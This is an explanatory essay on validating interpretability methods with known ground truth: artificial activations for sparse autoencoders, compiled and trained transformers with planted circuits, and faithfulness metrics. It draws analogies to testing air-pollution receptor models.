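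If the profiles are instead (4, 3) and (3, 4), as might happen with two kinds of vehicle exhaust, the true reading is (70, 70), and the same 2% errors change it to (71.4, 68.6). CMB now returns 11.4 and 8.6 units, so each estimate is off by 14%. The two estimates still add to 20 units and fit the reading perfectly. An experimenter who scored only the total would find no error, so a useful test has to score each source separately.

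Watson and Chow (2014), in *The Role of Receptor Models in Creating a Weight-of-Evidence Emission Reduction Strategy*, criticized a study in India for overlooking that several of its source profiles were too similar to separate. They argued that sensitivity tests would have shown this, and that the sources therefore needed broader labels.

Simulations can also test a model's error estimates. If an analyst fits 100 simulated data sets and the 95% intervals contain the true contribution in only 60 of them, the intervals are too narrow. The analyst can't run this check with real air samples because the true contribution is unknown.

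### How researchers make artificial activations

The neural network version starts from the idea that a network's activations are sums of a few features, each with its own pattern. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the researchers made such sums themselves:

1. They drew 3,200 random patterns of 100 numbers each, all of the same length. These were the true features.
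2. For each sample, they switched every feature on or off at random, so that about 20 were active.
3. They gave each active feature a random strength, usually close to 1.
4. They multiplied each active pattern by its strength and added up the results. The SAE received only the 100 numbers that came out.

In symbols, a sample is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i f_i$$

where f is a feature's pattern, c is its strength and b is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not. This is the receptor model's sum of profiles and contributions, without the measurement error.

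The team made two versions of the data. In one, every feature had the same 0.625% chance of being active. In the other, which resembles real networks more closely, the most common features appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 316,000. In both versions, the SAEs had the right settings, with room for 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, although nobody knows either number for a real network.

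Korznikov and colleagues note that previous artificial data typically had about twice as many features as dimensions (the numbers in each sample), whereas theirs had 32 times as many. Some earlier toy experiments used fewer than ten features in total.

### Matching a learned feature to a true one

An SAE's features come out in no particular order, so the experimenter needs a rule for deciding whether it has found a given true feature. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two patterns and ignores their size:

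$$\cos(f, d) = \frac{f \cdot d}{\lVert f \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for patterns at right angles. Korznikov and colleagues scored each true feature by its highest similarity to any learned feature, and they describe a score above 0.8 as a match. With 3,200 random learned features, a true feature would typically score only about 0.34, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce a match.

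But a score of 0.8 still allows considerable mixing. If two true features are at right angles, a learned feature made of 0.8 of the first and 0.6 of the second will match the first. An equal blend scores 0.71 with each, so it matches neither.

The rule also lets one learned feature match several true ones. In the earlier example of a French recipe, the true patterns were (1, 0, 1) for French and (0, 1, 1) for food. Suppose an SAE learns only the combined pattern (1, 1, 2) and a meaningless one, (1, −1, 0). The combined pattern has a similarity of 0.87 with both French and food, so both would count as found under this rule.

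*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this by pairing the features one to one. The combined pattern can then match only one true feature. The other has to pair with the meaningless pattern, with a score of 0.5 (ignoring the sign), and the average falls to 0.68.

### Good reconstruction, poor recovery

Korznikov and colleagues compared feature recovery with explained variance, the share of variation in the data that an SAE reproduces. They tested four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. TopK keeps a fixed number for each sample, while BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number per sample across a batch. JumpReLU keeps every feature that exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka must also reconstruct the data using only the first part of its list of features.

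When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, with BatchTopK matching 3. With thousands of patterns to choose from and only 100 numbers to reproduce, an SAE can combine about 20 wrong patterns into roughly the right total. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its stricter limit.

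When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The low percentages give equal weight to a feature that appears once in 300,000 samples and one that appears once in 16. In this data, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE that found exactly the features in either group would therefore miss most of the features but a much smaller share of the activity.

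The rare features matter most for some purposes, such as finding the cause of an unusual behaviour. Rarity also cannot explain the first result, because all the features in that case were equally common.

### Real activations and partly random SAEs

The team then turned to a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had an important part fixed at random values. If a standard test measures whether an SAE has found real features, the ordinary SAEs should do much better on it.

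In the frozen decoder version, the features' patterns kept their random starting values. In the soft-frozen version, each pattern could change during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting values. In the frozen encoder version, training could change the threshold at which each feature became active, but not which combinations of activations it responded to. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at one layer.

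| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Training the patterns hardly improved how well the features predicted a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this test. With tens of thousands of features, some will track almost any concept by chance. A language model's descriptions of the features were also nearly as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90).

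Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across two models and several layers, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better concept prediction in 21 and better editing in 20.

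The soft-frozen SAE is also only partly random, because a pattern with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to something it learned in training. The team therefore raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which limits the similarity to anything learned to about 0.3. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68. This stricter test is better evidence that a high editing score does not require accurate features.

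### A larger test with related features

The features in the first test were independent of one another, which is unrealistic. A text about golden retrievers is also about dogs, and the same animal is seldom described as both a dog and a bird. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included such relationships in SynthSAEBench. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranged 10,880 of them in trees, where a child feature can be active only if its parent is. Features with the same parent exclude each other, and some features tend to appear together. About 34 features are active at a time.

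They trained five types of SAE, each with room for only 4,096 features, because an SAE for a real language model probably also has too few. Besides matching the patterns, they scored whether each learned feature was active on the right samples. Suppose a learned feature is active on 100 samples, 90 of which contain the true feature, and the true feature appears in 120 samples in total. The learned feature's precision is 90% and its recall is 75%, which combine to give an F1 score of 0.82.

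Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score, about 0.88, and the best matches between patterns, but they reconstructed the data poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, reconstructed the data best but scored poorly on the other two measures. A researcher who chose an SAE by its reconstruction would therefore have rejected the type that recovered the features best.

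Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then changed the number of dimensions to see why. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance as the overlap grew, even though its features became less accurate. Its flexible way of choosing features apparently lets it fit the overlaps.

For comparison, simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.97. The labels marked when each feature was active, which gave the classifiers an unfair advantage, but this result shows that the activations contained the information that the SAEs failed to extract.

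A follow-up, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), uses the same artificial data to test the benchmarks themselves. It compares 35 trained SAEs with deliberately damaged ones and with an "oracle" that has the first 4,096 true features and their exact activity. In one damaged version, the features are active at the usual times but their patterns are swapped. A sound benchmark should rank the oracle first and the damaged SAEs near the bottom. A benchmark that failed to do this on artificial data would be hard to trust on a language model, where no oracle exists.

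### Tests that share the method's assumptions

The main objection to artificial data is that experimenters usually generate them from the same equation that the method assumes. Watson and Chow explain that the full mass balance equation behind the receptor models includes a term for chemical changes between the source and the monitor, which CMB sets to 1 or takes from another method. Air simulated by multiplying fixed profiles by daily contributions leaves out these changes. A receptor model could pass a test on such data and still fail at the Grand Canyon, where the share of the plant's sulfur that had become sulfate varied greatly with the clouds.

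A more demanding simulation would start from emissions, wind and chemistry, and calculate what reaches the monitor. The receptor model would then be tested on source profiles that change, as they do in real air.

Artificial activations have the same weakness, because both tests used sums of a few fixed patterns, which is the structure an SAE assumes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts in real networks may not work this way. They also say that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are related, so the benchmark's settings are partly guesses.

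They reply that this makes failure more informative. If an SAE cannot recover features when its central assumption is true, they see little hope for it on a real language model, where the assumption may be false. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that more realistic data would only be harder.

This is a good reply, but it assumes the artificial data are easier in every important respect, which may not be true. In the test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, the patterns are so crowded that the other active features typically disturb the reading of any one feature by about half its own strength. In SynthSAEBench, the disturbance is about a fifth. If a real network is less crowded than the first test, its features could be easier to find, even if they are related in complicated ways.

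The TopK results also show that success on artificial data may not carry over to a real language model. TopK recovered nearly all the equally common features, but on Gemma-2-2B its partly random versions remained competitive with the fully trained one, as they did for the other types of autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK succeeded because the artificial data was simplified.

The objection matters more for some conclusions than for others. One clear counterexample is enough to show that good reconstruction does not guarantee accurate features, and it need not resemble a language model. But the 7% to 9% recovery rate depends on the number of features, their frequencies and how much they overlap, so an SAE trained on a real model may find a different share of its features.

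Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer some evidence that their data are realistic enough to be useful. Several patterns seen in language models also appear in their benchmark, including the strong results of Matryoshka SAEs despite poor reconstruction. But the authors knew about these patterns when they published the benchmark. The evidence would be more convincing if the benchmark predicted a difference between two new types of SAE before anyone had tried them on a language model.

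### Are learned features the right thing to look for?

Both tests also assume that the meaningful parts of a network are hidden features that an SAE can find, rather than the neurons themselves. In an early paper on SAEs, Anthropic (2023) argued against treating neurons as the meaningful parts because many of them respond to unrelated things. For example, one well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

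The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' patterns overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small artificial networks in 2022. They wrote, in a passage quoted in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, that the best test of these toy models was whether their predictions matched observations of neurons that respond to several things.

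In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, including himself, had misread those observations. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. The circuit seemed to show a network storing a car feature among dog neurons, but he now says that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons. If he is right, the toy models have less support.

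Cammarata thinks many neurons that appear to have unrelated functions have extended one function step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, his team estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and the team did not yet understand 2% to 4%.

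The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says the figure changes with how analysts treat weak activity, and that nobody should rely on the exact number. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. An analyst could call this one job or several.

An experimenter could also check the 90% figure with a planted test, by combining the texts that activate two unrelated neurons, presenting them as the texts for a single neuron and counting how often the checkers noticed two separate patterns. If they often found a plausible explanation connecting the two, the figure would be too high.

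In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output shows the connection, because it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

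Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's general view but does not confirm his 90% figure, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different cases. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so an attribution to a single neuron could still be misleading.

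Two other studies support using neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAE features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in parts of another model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a separate model was also 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. This does test prediction, but random text is an easy comparison, so a description as vague as "sport" could pass even if the neuron responded only to tennis.

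inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the 92.2% figure came from a single model. The post reports a test of 23 open models, each of which was allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron has one clear job, nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts. One particular behaviour may depend on far fewer, but researchers still have to find them. The post did not test the 90% claim.

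The two sides may also be partly right about different places in the network. A language model passes information between layers in a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, while the neurons are inside the layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, so evidence that neurons are easy to understand does not show that there was nothing for those SAEs to find.

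Groups of neurons are another candidate. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) finds them with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, a relative of PMF that requires only one of its two matrices to be non-negative. The resulting features steered a model's behaviour better than SAE features did, which is evidence that they affect the output. But the method has fewer restrictions than PMF, so it needs at least as much protection against rotational ambiguity.

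Artificial data built according to each view could help settle the dispute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose generating data under different theories of how networks represent concepts, training SAEs on each kind, and comparing how they learn with how SAEs learn on real language models. If the theories led to clearly different results, researchers could see which one best matches real models.

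## Transformers built to contain a known circuit

Artificial activations contain known features, but a formula generates them rather than a network that performs a task. To test claims about circuits, researchers need a working network in which they know what each component does. They have built such networks either by writing the weights directly or by training a network to follow a plan.

### From a short program to a set of weights

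Modern language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which consist of neurons, process each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results to it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations roughly match what the two kinds of layer can do.

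One example program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

1. Mark every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the text "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr lists the program's steps and the values each can take, then translates the steps using a library of hand-designed parts. Step 1 becomes an MLP layer that works as a lookup table. Steps 2 and 3 become a single attention head, which gives equal weight to the selected positions and almost none to the rest, so it outputs the average of the marks. Tracr then arranges the parts in layers and writes out the weights.

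The finished network stores 14 numbers at each position: 12 describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. It has four layers because attention and MLP layers must alternate, starting with attention, but the first and last layers do nothing. A method that attributes the behaviour to the first attention layer is therefore wrong, and showing this doesn't require comparing it with a second method.

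The weights of a compiled network look nothing like those of a trained one. Tracr reserves separate numbers for every variable throughout the network, so a researcher can find the fraction by reading a single number. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero. Compiled networks also often have more layers than they need, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). RASP programs return one definite answer, while a language model raises or lowers the probability of many possible next words.

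Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer numbers. The fraction program worked about as well with 6 numbers as with 14. A sorting program also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones. The original network recorded where each item should go by switching on one of several numbers, whereas the compressed network seemed to use the size of a single number. Compression therefore made the network more realistic, but the program that served as the known answer no longer described it exactly.

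### Training a network to follow the program

Gupta and colleagues kept the program but trained new weights. They assigned each step of the program to an attention head or MLP layer in a new network, which also had spare heads. They then trained the network so that the assigned components carried out their steps and the spare heads did not affect the answer. They call this strict interchange intervention training.

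The method uses activation patching during training. Let H be the compiled program and N the new network. The notation N(b; W ← s) means the output of N on input b after the activity of component W has its value from another input, s. The training minimizes three errors:

$$L_{\text{interchange}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(H(b; V \leftarrow s),\ N(b; \Pi(V) \leftarrow s)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N(b; W \leftarrow s)\big)$$

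$$L_{\text{behaviour}} = \sum_{b} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N(b)\big)$$

V is a step of the program, Π(V) is the component assigned to it, W is a spare component and y is the correct answer. The interchange loss requires patching a program step to have the same effect as patching its assigned component in the network. The strictness loss requires the answer to stay correct when a spare component is patched. The behaviour loss requires the correct answer when nothing is patched.

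The strictness loss is new, and it penalizes the network when patching a component outside the plan changes the answer. Suppose a network should calculate 3x + 2 by adding the outputs of three components, and only the first is part of the plan. Without the strictness loss, training could produce components that output 3x + 2, x and −x. For x = 1, the total is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Patching the first component with its value for x = 4 changes the total to 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is also what the program would give. But patching the second component with its value for x = 4 changes the total to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when it should stay at 5.

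In the experiments, networks trained without the strictness loss had spare components with large effects, but in networks trained with it, patching a spare component almost never changed the answer.

The original strictness loss patches only one spare component at a time, so it can miss spare heads that compensate for each other. For 69 newer networks, Gupta and colleagues instead gave each spare component a 50% chance of being patched and patched all the selected components at once. Their comparison of circuit-discovery methods uses 16 earlier networks, which they trained with the original loss.

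InterpBench, the resulting collection, contains 86 small networks. Of these, 85 follow RASP programs, some written by GPT-4, for tasks such as removing repeated words or spotting spam keywords. The last follows a simplified version of a circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the language model GPT-2. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". One component detects the repeated name, a second passes this information on, and a third promotes every other name.

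### Scoring a proposed circuit against the true one

When the circuit is known, researchers can count a method's mistakes. Suppose a network has 100 connections, or edges, between its components, and 12 of them belong to the circuit. A method returns 15 edges, and 9 of those are in the circuit. Its precision, the share of returned edges that are in the circuit, is 9/15 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of the circuit's edges that it returned, is 9/12 = 0.75.

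Overall accuracy would be misleading here. The method classifies 91 of the 100 edges correctly, but a method that returned no edges would classify 88 correctly.

Most methods score every edge and leave the cut-off to the user, so researchers often report the AUROC rather than choose a cut-off. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

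When true edges are rare, a method can have a high AUROC but low precision. The method above returned 6 of the 88 false edges. With the same recall and false alarm rate in a network of 10,000 edges, 12 of them true, it would return 9 true edges and about 681 false ones. Its precision would fall to 1.3%, although its AUROC could stay the same.

### Which methods found the built circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 networks:

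- ACDC starts with the whole network and removes edges one at a time, leaving out those whose removal barely changes the output.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge at once. It multiplies the change in a component's activity by the slope of the output, which is how fast the output responds to a small change.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two inputs.
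- Subnetwork probing learns an on-off switch for each component, with a penalty for leaving switches on. The team also tested a version with a switch for each edge.

EAP can fail when the output levels off as a component's activity increases. Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the activity goes from 0 to 5, and then stays at 1. Patching the activity from 10 to 0 lowers the output by 1. But the slope at 10 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. The average slope between 0 and 10 is 0.1, which gives the correct effect of 0.1 × 10 = 1.

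ACDC did best overall, though its lead was not always meaningful. The table shows how often ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen network was higher than another method's on a randomly chosen network, counting ties as half.

| ACDC compared with | How often ACDC scored higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 54% | 0.03 |

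Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than both versions of subnetwork probing but indistinguishable from EAP-IG. A simpler reading of the second column is that ACDC, EAP-IG and the edge version of subnetwork probing were about equally good, and the other two were worse.

Tests on the known circuits settled whether ACDC or subnetwork probing performs better. Conmy and colleagues had earlier compared the two on a few tasks, mostly using circuits that researchers had found by hand, and they had performed about equally well.

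Circuits found by hand are a doubtful standard. In GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues found that patching a component inside the accepted IOI circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. Some outside components had larger effects than some inside ones. The first MLP layer, which the original study did not examine, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. A method that correctly included this layer would be marked down for it. Researchers still use this standard. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, scores its method by how well it recovers such circuits.

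Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used InterpBench to test CircuitLasso, a method that never intervenes in the network. It records activations on many inputs and uses regression to find which components predict later ones. Its structural accuracy matched that of EAP and EAP-IG with much less computation. This is encouraging for inference from observational data, which is usually all that receptor modellers have. But they measured accuracy by counting the edges that would have to be added or removed to reach the true circuit, which is lenient towards methods that return too few edges. In the example with 100 edges, the method needs 9 corrections and an empty circuit needs only 12.

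### One known circuit and four ordinary models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies some of the same methods to four ordinary language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores methods by the faithfulness of the circuits they find. The team also trained a fifth model in the style of InterpBench, with a known IOI circuit, and scored methods on it by AUROC.

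Faithfulness compares a circuit C with the whole network N and with ∅, the network after every component has been patched:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is how much higher the network scores the right answer than the wrong one. If m is 5 for the whole network, −3 with everything patched and 3 for the circuit alone, then f = 6/8 = 0.75.

A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so the benchmark measures f at sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One summary, CMD, is the average distance between f and 1, so 0 is best. The other, CPR, is the average of f. CPR can exceed 1, because leaving out components that favour the wrong answer can make a circuit perform better than the full model. EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.20 on Gemma-2.

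The table gives some of the results for IOI.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, patching with average activity | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
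| EAP-IG, averaging between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned switches | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no patching) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching was the most faithful method on GPT-2, but on the known circuit its AUROC was 0.28, worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because it is slow, so they could only run it on fewer examples. They also note that it measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. There may also be a systematic cause, since the method tended to rank true edges below false ones.

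Across the ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tested on all three networks, AUROC on the known circuit had a rank correlation of about zero with faithfulness on GPT-2 and 0.65 with faithfulness on Qwen-2.5. Faithfulness on an ordinary model therefore did not reliably predict accuracy on the built one. A method may still find the right circuit in GPT-2 and the wrong one in the built network, so this does not prove that faithful circuits are wrong. Calculating both scores on the same built network would give a cleaner comparison.

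Small differences in the AUROC column also mean little, because the column covers only one network. Random scores averaged 0.44 over three attempts rather than the expected 0.5, and most of the better methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81.

Results since then have included only faithfulness scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team repeatedly resampled the training examples and dropped edges that helped the right answer in some samples and hurt it in others. Its CMD for IOI was 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Qwen-2.5. Another team combined several existing methods and raised the best CPR on GPT-2 from 2.30 to 2.43. Neither team's results include a score on the known circuit. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) also evaluates its circuits with CPR and CMD.

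The competition used a private test set with names and objects absent from the public examples. This guards against circuits that work only on familiar sentences, but it cannot show whether the circuits contain the right edges.

A second part of the benchmark tests claims about where a network stores an intermediate result. When adding 17 and 25, for example, a network might store the carried 1. Researchers replace the activity at the proposed location with the activity recorded there for 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the location is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons for locating such results. A method that learns its own directions from examples of the expected changes did best, though it had the advantage of being trained for the specific variable.

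### When the true circuit fails the test

Faithfulness can substitute for truth only if the true circuit passes a faithfulness test. Gupta and colleagues checked this on their 16 networks by fixing every component outside the known circuit at its average activity. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks, but was zero on the program that calculates the fraction of "x".

The zero accuracy is partly due to a strict rule that counted an answer as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy was 84%, but an error of 0.25 is large for a fraction that only ranges from 0 to 1.

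The test may give this result because the strictness loss patched spare components one at a time during training, while the test replaces them all at once. If ten spare components each shift the result by 0.02, none exceeds the tolerance alone, but together they can shift it by 0.2. Gupta and colleagues also warn that replacing so many components pushes the network into states it never reaches in normal use. Either way, a researcher who relied on this test would have rejected the circuit the network was trained to contain.

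The failure also raises some doubt about the known circuits. Some spare components had large effects when they were individually set to zero, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true". They also note that researchers widely regard setting activity to zero as an unreliable test. The training therefore guarantees the circuit's location only under the kinds of patching it used.

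Researchers had already found that faithfulness depends on how the test is designed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six design choices, including whether to patch components or edges and what to replace the original activity with. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

The choice of replacement activity determines what the circuit has to do. In the IOI task, researchers might use activity from a similar sentence about three other people. Components that handle grammar then behave much as before, so the circuit doesn't need to include them. Setting their activity to zero removes their contribution to grammar, and the same circuit may fail. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

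The benchmark results show the same effect. The benchmark's faithfulness tests replace activity with activity from another input, and methods that searched with this kind of replacement did better than methods that used average activity. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search then resembles the test. On the known circuit, where the score depends only on the edges, EAP did slightly better with average activity.

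### Several circuits for one behaviour

A faithful circuit may also be one of many. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task in which a text contains a sequence such as "A B C D", later repeats "A B C", and the model should continue with "D". They used ACDC to extract circuits from five models on five sets of words (common, rare, two in between and a mixture). Three repeats of each combination gave 75 circuits.

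The circuits for common and rare words contained different edges, but the models may still copy both kinds of word in the same way. Edges found only in one group's circuit also improved copying for the other groups. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs with the same group of words also gave different circuits.

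A network with several routes to the same answer may have no single smallest circuit, so two different circuits can both be right. This resembles rotational ambiguity in receptor models, except that a city's pollution has one true set of sources, even if the data cannot identify it. Scoring with precision and recall assumes one correct circuit, which is reasonable for a built network only if training has removed the backup routes.

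To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the text or use a memorized answer, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, patching and similar interventions confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the team's tests then found the difference. This makes their negative result for common and rare words more convincing, although the tests could still have missed a very small difference.

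They also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look much better. If a method selects one of the 50 edges that leave an attention head, for example, many studies keep all 50 when they test the circuit. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edge. Testing with all the edges can show whether the head matters, but not whether the method found the right connections.

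A circuit can also be faithful without being specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, EAP-IG chose mostly the same components across different examples of a task. But disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits for other tasks. Many of the components seem to be needed for almost anything the model does.

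Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. Disabling a circuit harmed performance on its own task far more than on other tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with another method, relevance patching. Circuits from the two methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, which is the number of shared components divided by the number in at least one of the circuits. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

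An overlap of 0.23 limits how accurate both methods can be. If the two circuits are the same size, they share about 37% of their components. If a single true circuit of that size exists, the average recall of the two methods is at most 69%, which they reach only if the true circuit contains all the shared components and each of its other components appears in one of the two circuits. Either at least one method misses a large part of the true circuit, or there is no single true circuit.

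Researchers have started to report several checks together, partly because of the problems with faithfulness. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, a software library with six checks. Two measure faithfulness with different kinds of replacement. The others test whether the circuit stays similar when the data are resampled, still works when the prompts are altered, beats random circuits of the same size and carries over to a related task.

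These checks would expose many weak circuits, but like the internal checks in the New Jersey soil study, none compares the result with a known answer. Researchers could test the six checks on InterpBench by scoring the true circuit alongside deliberately wrong ones, such as copies with a few true edges exchanged for false ones, and counting how often the true circuit scored better.

### Would success carry over to trained networks?

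The main objection to built networks is that a method may succeed on them but fail on an ordinary language model. Lindner and colleagues accept this for compiled networks and call tests on them "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Some methods could exploit how tidily Tracr stores its variables.

InterpBench reduces this problem. Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of three networks that calculate the fraction of "x". On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the compiled network was 6.87 away from an ordinarily trained one, and the InterpBench network was 0.16 away. They then ran ACDC at different settings and tracked how each network's accuracy changed as ACDC removed components. Over five tasks, these changes had a correlation with those in ordinarily trained networks of 0.80 for InterpBench networks and 0.57 for compiled ones.

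But this comparison used ordinarily trained networks that were small and performed only one task, so it does not show that InterpBench networks resemble large language models. Networks with similar distributions of weights can also use those weights in very different ways.

The built networks are much easier than real models in one respect, the size of each component's effect. In the built IOI network, patching a typical component of the circuit changed the answer 99% of the time, compared with an average of 2.8% for GPT-2's accepted circuit. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may spread the task over more components or have more backups. Strict training discourages this because it trains spare components not to affect the answer. A method that finds the large effects in a built network could therefore miss the small, shared ones in a real model.

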